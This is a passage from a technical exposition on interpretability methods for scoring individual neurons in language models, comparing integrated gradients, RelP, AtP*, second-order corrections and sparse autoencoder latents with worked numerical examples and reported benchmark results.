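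With only ten steps, the choice of endpoints noticeably affects the score. Marks and colleagues place the first point at the counterfactual and stop one step short of the original. For neuron D, four of the ten points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) fall on the steep part, which gives a score of 7.2. Arora and colleagues start one step later and finish at the original, so only three points fall on the steep part and the score is 5.4. With 100 steps, the two versions give 6.12 and 5.94.

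### The sum property

The scores of C and D add up to 8, which is exactly how much the metric fell. This is the sum property, which many papers call completeness. It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit.

To see why it holds, suppose all the neurons in a layer move along the path together. Over a very small step, the change in the metric is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's slope times the distance it moved. Adding up the steps gives the total change on one side and the sum of the scores on the other:

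Σ_u s_u = m(x) − m(x′)

Gradient times difference has no such guarantee. Its scores add up to 2 when we take the gradient at the original and to 20 when we take it at the counterfactual. For integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution* recommends comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change and using more steps if the two disagree. In the example, the ten-step estimates add up to 9.2 and 7.4 instead of 8, so ten steps are too few.

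The formula covers the whole change only if everything the model computes passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP block, so the neurons of one block account for only part of the change.

The sum property also fixes only the total of the scores, not how it is divided among the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution* illustrates this with the function min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight path, x₁ is the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it the full score of 1. Another method changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 0.5. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and the paper concedes that preferring one is somewhat subjective. Its main argument for the straight path is that no other single path always gives equal scores to two inputs that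 play the same role and have the same values.

Integrated gradients takes more computation than gradient times difference, and it isn't always more accurate. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, tested both on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those for a blank image, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first layer they tested, the average error was 457.9 for integrated gradients with ten steps and 457.3 for gradient times difference. Integrated gradients took 564 seconds to run, and gradient times difference took 14. The researchers warn against generalising from this result, because gradient times difference fails when neurons saturate.

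### Moving one neuron or all of them

In the four-neuron example, each neuron contributes to the metric independently, but in a real model, the effect of changing one neuron often depends on whether the others change too.

Suppose two neurons P and Q both go from 0 on the counterfactual to 1 on the original, and the metric is their product, so it rises from 0 to 1. If P moves while Q stays at its original value of 1, the slope for P is always 1, and P gets a score of 1. Q also gets 1 by the same reasoning, so the scores add up to 2. If the neurons move together, the slope for P equals Q's current value, which averages 0.5 along the path. Each neuron then gets 0.5, and the scores add up to 1.

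Now suppose either neuron is enough by itself, so that the metric is min(1, P + Q). If one neuron moves while the other stays at 1, the metric doesn't change, so both neurons score 0 and the scores miss the whole effect. If the neurons move together, the metric rises until both reach 0.5 and then levels off, which again gives each neuron a score of 0.5.

When the path moves only one neuron, the score with enough steps is exactly the effect of patching that neuron alone, as in activation patching. A neuron with a backup therefore scores zero. A path that moves all neurons divides the total change among them, so redundant neurons still get credit. The two scores measure different things, so neither should be treated as an approximation of the other.

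The choice also depends on compute. Moving each neuron in a separate pass would take even more compute than activation patching, so Marks and colleagues process units in parallel if none of them depends on another, such as the units in one layer. Units in successive layers can't be processed together, because setting the later unit's activation would block the earlier unit's influence on it. The compute required therefore grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the model. Moving a whole layer at once is a compromise between the two kinds of path, and the resulting scores divide the layer's effect among its units.

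A path that starts at the input takes less compute for deep models. The researcher mixes the embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors that represent their tokens) in gradually changing proportions, which shifts all activations in the model. One set of N passes then covers every layer. The disadvantage is that the mixtures don't correspond to any actual text.

Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the first score of this kind, called conductance. They used the chain rule to work out how much of the input's integrated gradients passes through each hidden neuron. Their implementation was slow, which is why they tested only 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues then proved that conductance is equal to a much simpler sum:

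s_u ≈ Σ_k (∂m/∂n_u at step k) × (n_u at step k − n_u at step k−1)

A more common version for language models, called IG-inputs, averages the gradients first, then multiplies by the total change in activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this is accurate only if the neuron's activation changes at a fairly steady rate. Suppose the activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 2 in the second half, where the gradient is 3. Conductance gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 6. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 2, which gives 4, because the average includes the gradient from the first half, where the activation didn't change.

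Which score looks best depends on the test. When Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters one at a time, the effect had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.79 with conductance. They argue that this test favours the gradient because removing a single filter is similar to measuring a slope. They also used each score to choose five filters, then trained simple classifiers on them to distinguish five kinds of image. Averaged over four such tasks, accuracy was 69% with conductance, 57% with gradient times activation and 47% with activation alone. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and gradient times activation shrank to about three percentage points.

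### RelP

RelP tries to avoid the errors of a local gradient without the cost of many steps. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a different coefficient:

s_u = (n_u(x) − n_u(x′)) ρ_u

To find ρ_u, they run the model normally on the original example and compute the gradient as if certain quantities inside the network were constants. Computing the score takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The rules for what to hold constant come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a classifier's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. There are four main rules for transformers.

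**Normalisation.** Before each block, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Scaling the whole vector therefore leaves the result unchanged, so multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives scores that sum to zero. For the vector (3, 4), the size is 3.54 and the first output is 3 / 3.54 = 0.85, but the two inputs score 0.54 and −0.54. RelP treats the 3.54 as a constant, so the inputs score 0.85 and 0, which add up to the output.

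**Activation function.** Llama and similar models use the SiLU function, which multiplies its input z by a number σ(z) between 0 and 1. For z = 2, σ(z) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09 because σ(z) also increases with z, so gradient times input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP holds σ(z) constant at 0.88, so the product equals the output of 1.76.

**Attention.** An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions. The weights also depend on the input, but RelP holds them constant, so a neuron gets credit only for its effect on the vectors and not for influencing where the head attends. In the sentence about Mary and John, a neuron might help a head attend to "Mary" without affecting what the head copies from there. RelP would score this neuron's effect on the head as zero, even if patching the neuron would change the model's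 answer.

A gated MLP multiplies two projections. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6. The gradient is 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so gradient times value is 6 for each, or 12 in total. The half rule divides both gradients by two so that the total equals the product. Without it, a score would double each time it passed back through a gated MLP, and after ten of them it would be 1,024 times too large.

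Linear layers can keep their ordinary gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also describe variants that reduce noise or give more weight to positive contributions. A drawback of the method is that, unlike integrated gradients, it requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

Arora and colleagues prove that these rules give RelP its own sum property. With the constants fixed and the half rule in place, each operation passes its score back to its inputs without losing or doubling any of it. The proof applies when the baseline is zero, so that the scores add up to the metric itself. If the model has bias terms, they also receive part of the total.

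To apply RelP to neuron D, we can treat min(1, D) like the activation function, as D multiplied by a constant. At D = 3 the output is 1, so the constant is 1/3. The coefficient is 6 × 1/3 = 2, and D's score is 3 × 2 = 6, which is correct. The scores for the whole example are:

| Score | A | B | C | D | Sum | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | 0 |
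| Raw gradient | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Gradient × difference, at the original | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × difference, at the counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | N or more |
| RelP | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

RelP matches integrated gradients here partly because D's counterfactual activation is zero. If it were 0.5, patching D would lower the metric by 3, and integrated gradients would also give 3. RelP would give 2.5 × 2 = 5, because its constant depends only on how the function behaves at the original, not the counterfactual.

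The result also depends on how we write the function. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − D) equals min(1, D) for every value of D. But at D = 3 the input of the ReLU is −2 and its output is 0, so the constant is also 0 and D gets no score. The 6 goes to the constant term 1 instead. *Axiomatic Attribution* criticises layer-wise relevance propagation for this reason, arguing that two networks with identical outputs should get identical scores. Integrated gradients over the inputs meets this requirement. The objection is less serious when studying a single model with a fixed architecture, but it means that RelP's accuracy has to be tested.

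Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with real activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped. RelP improved on attribution patching most for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP blocks. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and the researchers suggest that attention may need more carefully chosen rules. Arora and colleagues have since shown that RelP also works well on individual neurons.

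The choice of score strongly affects which neurons a researcher finds. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied RelP and integrated gradients over the inputs to six tasks in five models. They took the highest-scoring 10% of units for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They measured overlap as the number of units both methods found divided by the number either found. The overlap was 0.16 for neurons. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks it was 0.23, lower than the average overlap of 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. Some disagreement is natural, because integrated gradients divides up the total change along a path that moves every neuron, while RelP estimates the effect of patching one neuron. But with so little overlap, a high score from one method is weak evidence that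 a neuron is responsible until someone patches or ablates it.

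## Measuring and correcting errors in the scores

The surest way to check gradient-based scores is to patch every unit and compare the results, but doing so makes the scores unnecessary. Several groups have therefore studied when attribution patching is inaccurate, so that they can correct its scores or at least recognise the doubtful ones. Here, a score's error is the effect that activation patching measures minus the effect that the gradient predicts, for one unit patched alone.

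### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and traced many missed units to two causes. The first is saturation, which made the gradient miss neuron D in the previous section. Attention is especially prone to saturation. A head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If only two positions matter and their scores differ by 6, the first gets a weight of 0.998. A patch that makes the scores equal lowers this weight by 0.498, to 0.5. But when the scores differ by 6, the weight changes by only about 0.0025 per unit of difference, so the gradient predicts a fall of 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015.

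The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key (the vectors from which a head calculates its attention scores) and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. It doesn't help with neurons, because their influence on later attention is still estimated with the ordinary gradient. A simpler safeguard for neurons is to score them after their nonlinearity, so that the gradient doesn't have to approximate their activation function.

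*EAP-GP* (2025) deals with saturation by changing the path of integrated gradients. Many steps on a straight path can fall where the gradient is close to zero, so the method follows the difference between the gradients on the two inputs. On a task about countries and their capitals, circuits with 0.8% of the model's connections had a faithfulness of 44% when chosen by attribution patching, 75% with integrated gradients and 83% with the new path. On subject-verb agreement, integrated gradients was slightly better once circuits contained at least 2% of the connections. These tests scored connections, so they are only indirect evidence about neurons.

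The second cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so that patching the neuron changes the metric by 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the predicted total is 0.01, which is only a tenth of the true effect.

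To catch such neurons, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. Blocking the layer that carries the −0.99 would reveal the 1.00. The method also raises the scores of neurons whose effects really do cancel, but patching the top neurons exposes these false positives. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, the method greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Of the three that Kramár and colleagues highlight, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its parts must have cancelled in some other way.

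Cancellation usually depends on the prompt, so averaging over many pairs of prompts reduces its effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for scoring neurons on a single pair and plain attribution patching for scoring them on a dataset.

### Attention that compensates for a patch

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem with softmax. Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If we ablate the first position's score, softmax moves the weight to the second position and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores changes the output. The gradient is also zero, because raising one weight lowers the other and both positions have the value 1.

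In this case attribution patching and activation patching both measure no effect for each score, so there is no approximation error to correct. GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, is meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. It computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, so positions with different values get more weight and the terms no longer cancel. Like RelP, it also treats the normalisation factor as constant and applies the half rule to products.

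On a public benchmark with two faithfulness measures, GIM found better circuits than integrated gradients by one measure and about equally good ones by the other. It is less suitable for estimating the effect of a single patch. Zhang and Wang, whose own correction is described below, found it less accurate than attribution patching for individual attention heads on 12 of 13 tasks. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, however, GIM reduced the error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Edin and colleagues assume that a patch would change all the interacting scores, and say that the right method depends on whether it would.

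### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose a correction that doesn't depend on knowing which mechanism caused the error. Let a be a unit's activation on the original example and δ the change that the patch makes to it. A Taylor expansion splits the true effect into three parts:

m(a + δ) − m(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term, the gradient g times the change δ, is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. For a single neuron, H is a number and the second term is ½Hδ². The remainder shrinks with the cube of δ, so for small patches the second term accounts for most of the error.

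Suppose the metric is a², and a changes from 1 to 0. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate of the effect is 2 × (−1) = −2, while the true effect is 0 − 1 = −1. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order correction is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, which brings the estimate to −1. The correction is exact because a² has no higher-order terms.

The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

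R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

Here the score is 1/2 = 0.5. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The denominator is the estimate because the true effect is unknown before patching. This can understate the error. In the example, the error is half the estimate but as large as the true effect.

Computing the whole Hessian would be impractical for large vectors, but the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product, Hδ. The first backward pass gives g. The dot product of g and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass through that calculation gives Hδ. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

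Zhang and Wang describe computing the corrections for all units from one shared product. But if δ contains the changes to every unit, the product also includes the interactions between them. An exact correction for one unit patched alone requires a separate product, which takes a lot of compute when repeated for thousands of neurons.

### Large patches and flat regions

For a large patch, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the metric is a⁵ and the same patch changes a from 1 to 0, the true effect is still −1. The first-order estimate is −5 and the correction is +10, so the corrected estimate is +5, which is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign.

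The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each, and adds the results. Five steps give −0.85 in this example. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², so doubling the number of steps reduces the bound to a quarter.

A single correction also fails where the metric is flat. Neuron D contributes 6 · min(1, D) to the metric. At its activation of 3, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so the corrected estimate is zero, although patching D to 0 changes the metric by −6. The reliability score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang treat a score with a zero denominator as infinite, so their procedure would flag D, but it would accept a neuron with a tiny gradient and even less curvature as reliable. Five steps give −3.6 for D, because only the last step starts below D = 1, where the metric depends on D.

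### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling facts, and choosing a later year after a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". For each prompt, they took the five attention heads with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

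| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |
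| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

One correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on names, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot, as in the a⁵ example. Figures are missing for larger models because integrating along a separate path for every head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. One correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours.

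The correction can change which heads a researcher finds. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly marked it as doubtful.

Even with five steps, the errors on factual prompts were still between 32% and 64%. More steps may not help. Integrated gradients along a path that moves only one head should converge on the true effect, but for Pythia-410M on names, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from something other than curvature, perhaps a mismatch between how the experiment computed the estimates and how it measured the true effects.

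### Local curvature and the evidence on neurons

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function is not enough to correct its score, though using it alone would take less compute. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network differed from this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting scores with local curvature produced errors above 750%. They conclude that most of the error arises in the network's later response to the patch.

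This conclusion is convincing for attention heads but less so for neurons. The local correction they describe doesn't multiply the activation function's curvature by the gradient from the neuron's output to the metric, which may explain part of the mismatch. Their measurements also show that the neuron's nonlinearity contributes substantially to the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons scored before the nonlinearity and 4.3% for neurons scored after it, although the network after the nonlinearity is the same in both cases.

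The second-order correction reduced the 35% error to 12%, but the 4.3% error only to 4.0%. In Pythia-2.8B, it reduced the error after the nonlinearity from 6.2% to 6.1%. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored at that point. All 14 comparisons in their main results concern attention heads, so the large improvements there don't apply to a map of ordinary neurons.

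### Flagging doubtful scores

Zhang and Wang combine these tools by scoring every unit with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged ones. They tested how well the reliability score identifies bad estimates, defined as those with an error above 50%, on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the units and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged units had bad estimates. A randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher reliability score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

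On GPT-2, correcting only the heads with a reliability score above 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the computation. It is doubtful that this reduces computation for a single correction, because the score and the correction both use ½δᵀHδ, so computing the score already gives the correction. Flagging is more useful for choosing which units should get a multi-step correction or an actual patch.

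### Correcting neurons with a few exact measurements

Another approach is to measure some of the errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many neurons' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, divides a layer's neurons into eight groups by the size of their scores and patches 64 neurons, eight from each group. It adds the median error of this sample to every unmeasured score, then uses another 192 patches to replace the largest remaining scores with exact values.

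The median keeps a few extreme errors from dominating the correction. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.084, which would be too large a correction for most neurons. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers estimated the shift from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

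They tested every MLP neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which makes this much stronger evidence about neurons than the earlier work. For Gemma, the total error as a share of the total effect was:

| Method | Names | Facts | Verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Patching the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
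| One correction for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% | 19 |
| Five-step correction for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 1.76% | 0.93% | 169–170 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

Plain attribution patching was already accurate in this setting. The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than patching all 14,336, so it has little use for neurons here. Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods, but patching the highest-scoring neurons also found nearly all of the ten most important ones, so the extra correction adds little for a researcher who only wants a shortlist.

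Zhang and colleagues also tried reusing errors from earlier prompts to correct average scores for attention heads on new ones. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but increased it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the sentences about names. The method had measured mostly heads with large scores, and their errors may not have been typical of the same heads on other prompts.

### Agreement can depend on the model

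Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the attention block's output in selected layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is not distinguishable from zero.

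Instructions with reversed directions caused some of the worst errors. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while activation patching found a clearly negative one. Leaving these instructions out raised the rank correlation only from 0.10 to 0.25. Whole attention outputs are much larger units than neurons, and Nanda found earlier that gradient estimates work worse for large units. Even so, the same method on the same tasks was reliable in one model and nearly useless in the other, so a good result in a published model is not enough to validate a map of a new model.

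### What to measure before trusting a map

A researcher should therefore check a sample of the scores using the same model, task and kind of contrast as the map. Patching the highest-scoring neurons reveals false positives. Patching another 32 to 64, drawn at random from across the range of scores, shows how accurate the rest of the map is. In the Guided-AP experiments, samples of this size were enough to estimate the typical error. The researcher should measure how often the predicted sign is right, how well the ranks agree, and how large the errors are compared with the true effects. These results should be reported separately for the highest-scoring and random neurons, because a few neurons with very large effects can produce a high correlation even if the other scores are mostly noise.

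A small random sample can't rule out rare but important misses. If none of 64 randomly chosen neurons has a serious error, as many as 4.6% of the layer's neurons could still have one, at 95% confidence. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that is about 650.

Kramár and colleagues test for this problem by patching many random subsets of units. For each unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the unit's own effect, and they then use a statistical test to set an upper limit on the effect of any unit outside the top of the ranking. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can miss neurons that can substitute for each other. On a dataset, each subset can use a different pair of prompts, so the test needs much less compute per pair. If the limit is still too high to be useful, it may be practical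 to patch every neuron in the few most important layers, which took one to two minutes per layer for a prompt in Gemma-2-9B.

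## Choosing between neurons and other units

Even an exact score for a unit is of limited use if the unit takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers long assumed that most neurons do, so they built circuits from attention heads or sparse autoencoder latents instead. Recent experiments have weakened the case against using neurons, partly because some earlier comparisons had scored the wrong coordinates.

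### Why single neurons seemed poor units

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Models can also spread one concept over several neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports both in a single prompt. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no neuron in layer 22 is dedicated to the colour, and three polysemantic neurons become active instead.

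Neurons are probably polysemantic because a model has too few of them. By Li and Subramani's count, Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, and it was trained on about two trillion tokens of text. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* that such a model often stores more facts than it has neurons, so a neuron has to represent several. A model can do this by representing each concept as a combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0) for Moscow, (0, 1) for even numbers and (1, 1) for red. Each neuron is polysemantic because it activates for two concepts, but later layers can still tell the three apart as long as Moscow and even numbers rarely occur together.

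A gradient map of these two neurons could be accurate and still mislead. If a contrast pair differs only in whether the text mentions red, both neurons get a score, and patching confirms that both contribute. But ablating both neurons to remove red also removes the model's representations of Moscow and even numbers.

To measure how selective neurons are for facts, Chen and colleagues picked the neurons associated with five kinds of fact, such as who works for whom, and varied the share of these facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The neurons were clearly active even at 0%, and their average activation changed little as the share increased. Latents chosen for the same facts were mostly inactive at 0% and became steadily more active as the share rose.

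### What latents offer and what they cost

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions v_i and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here f_i is the activation of latent i, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training reduces the error while penalising the use of many latents at once. For the two neurons above, the dictionary could have three latents, one for each concept. The penalty favours describing (1, 1) with the red latent alone over using the Moscow and even-number latents together. If the activations were (1.0, 0.8), the red latent might reproduce them as (0.9, 0.9), leaving an error of (0.1, −0.1).

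Few autoencoder latents are active at a time, so most of them score zero in a contrastive map. Li and Subramani used autoencoders with 425,984 latents in total for Gemma-2-2B, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 of them got a nonzero score on any one pair.

The error is harder to deal with. In the small model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that it made up 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Even a small error may matter, because variance measures its size and not its effect on the loss. They therefore score each error vector as an additional unit. Their circuits reproduced much less of the model's behaviour when they removed the error units for the residual stream. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The latents therefore leave out some of what the model computes. Each error unit is also a whole vector, so counting it as one unit makes a circuit of latents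 look smaller than it is.

### The subject-verb agreement experiments

The main comparison between latents and neurons uses four types of sentence in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb:

| Type | Prompt | Contrasting prompt | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
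| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

On this benchmark, Marks and colleagues found that latents did much better than neurons. In Pythia-70M, 100 latents and error units reproduced most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 and about 50,000. Ablating a few units from a circuit of latents destroyed the behaviour, but with neurons it took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

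However, these "neurons" were coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added the MLP's hidden layer, whose units are neurons in the narrower sense. For each sentence type, they scored the units on 300 training pairs, using the difference between the two verbs' logits as the metric. They then took the k highest-scoring units, set all the others of the same kind to their average activations, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. The latents used for comparison came from public autoencoders for the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream.

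With integrated gradients as the score, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, even though each layer has 14,336 hidden neurons to choose from and only 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which encourages computations to align with single hidden neurons. Nothing comparable happens at the output. If one hidden neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, its output weights spread this information over thousands of output coordinates, and a circuit of outputs needs many of them to recover it.

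At this point, neurons still did somewhat worse than latents. Scoring with RelP, which computes the gradient through linearised nonlinearities, closed the gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. MLP activations also had an advantage over MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B, where it was again about a hundredfold, and in Gemma-2-9B. Making the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B four times wider did not noticeably change the size of the latent circuits.

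The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that latents are much better units than the coordinates of the vectors that pass between the model's parts. They differ on neurons in the hidden layer, which Marks and colleagues did not test. The circuits also had to account for different amounts of the model's computation. Marks and colleagues ablated attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream together, whereas Arora and colleagues ablated one kind of unit at a time. Their 200 neurons therefore account for the contribution of the MLPs while attention works normally.

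### Scores without pairs

Contrast pairs are easy to write for verb agreement but not for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues also computed the scores from the original prompts alone, with zero as the baseline. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than the other representations, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results held whether they set the remaining units to their averages or to zero.

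These experiments still used a contrast, because the metric was the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They show that researchers can do without the second prompt, but not that the ordinary loss would find the same neurons. It remains unclear whether the ordinary loss would work for an open-ended behaviour with no obvious wrong answer to use as a contrast.

### Neurons and nodes

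Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. This makes sense for a map of one prompt, since a neuron can detect the plural at "secretaries" and do something else at "cars". But "200 neurons" may then be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. Their top 100 nodes for sentences with a prepositional phrase contain 91 distinct neurons. One neuron in layer 19 appears three times, at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. Of the 100 nodes, 82 are at the last noun, where the model has to produce the verb, and most of these are in late layers.

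The number of candidates grows as well. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a six-token prompt has about 2.75 million nodes. A circuit of 200 nodes is 0.007% of these, but if those nodes come from about 180 distinct neurons, the circuit includes 0.04% of the model's neurons. The difference is larger in long texts, where one neuron can be important at dozens of positions.

The way nodes are counted also matters for editing a model. An ablation can switch a neuron off at "secretaries" and leave it unchanged elsewhere, but deleting the neuron's weights switches it off at every position of every text. An ablation test that treats each position separately therefore doesn't show what would happen if the circuit's neurons were removed from the model.

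### Connections between neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together. To score the connections, Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible connections per example. They estimated how much of the target neuron's activation comes from the source neuron, then multiplied this share by the target's own score:

flow(s → t) = (n_s × ∂n_t/∂n_s) / n_t × score(t)

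Suppose the source has an activation of 3, and each increase of 1 in that activation adds 0.5 to the target's. The source then supplies 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of the target's activation. If the target's activation is 2, the source's share is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and if the target's score is 0.8, the flow is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The 0.5 is a derivative, computed as in RelP by treating the nonlinear parts of the network as constants.

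The derivative can include all routes from source to target or only the direct one. Keeping only the direct effect, by blocking the gradient at the MLPs in between, worked best. Circuits built this way reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000. Either way, this averages about 100 connections for each of the 1,000 neurons, which is far too dense to read as a diagram, even though the set of important neurons may be small.

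### The evidence from factual recall

*The Knowledge Microscope* tested a different behaviour, the recall of facts such as the capital of Flanders, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues selected neurons by integrated gradients and latents by how active they were, set the selected units to zero, and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer. Removing latents of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing neurons. Removing only the most active latent lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as removing a single neuron.

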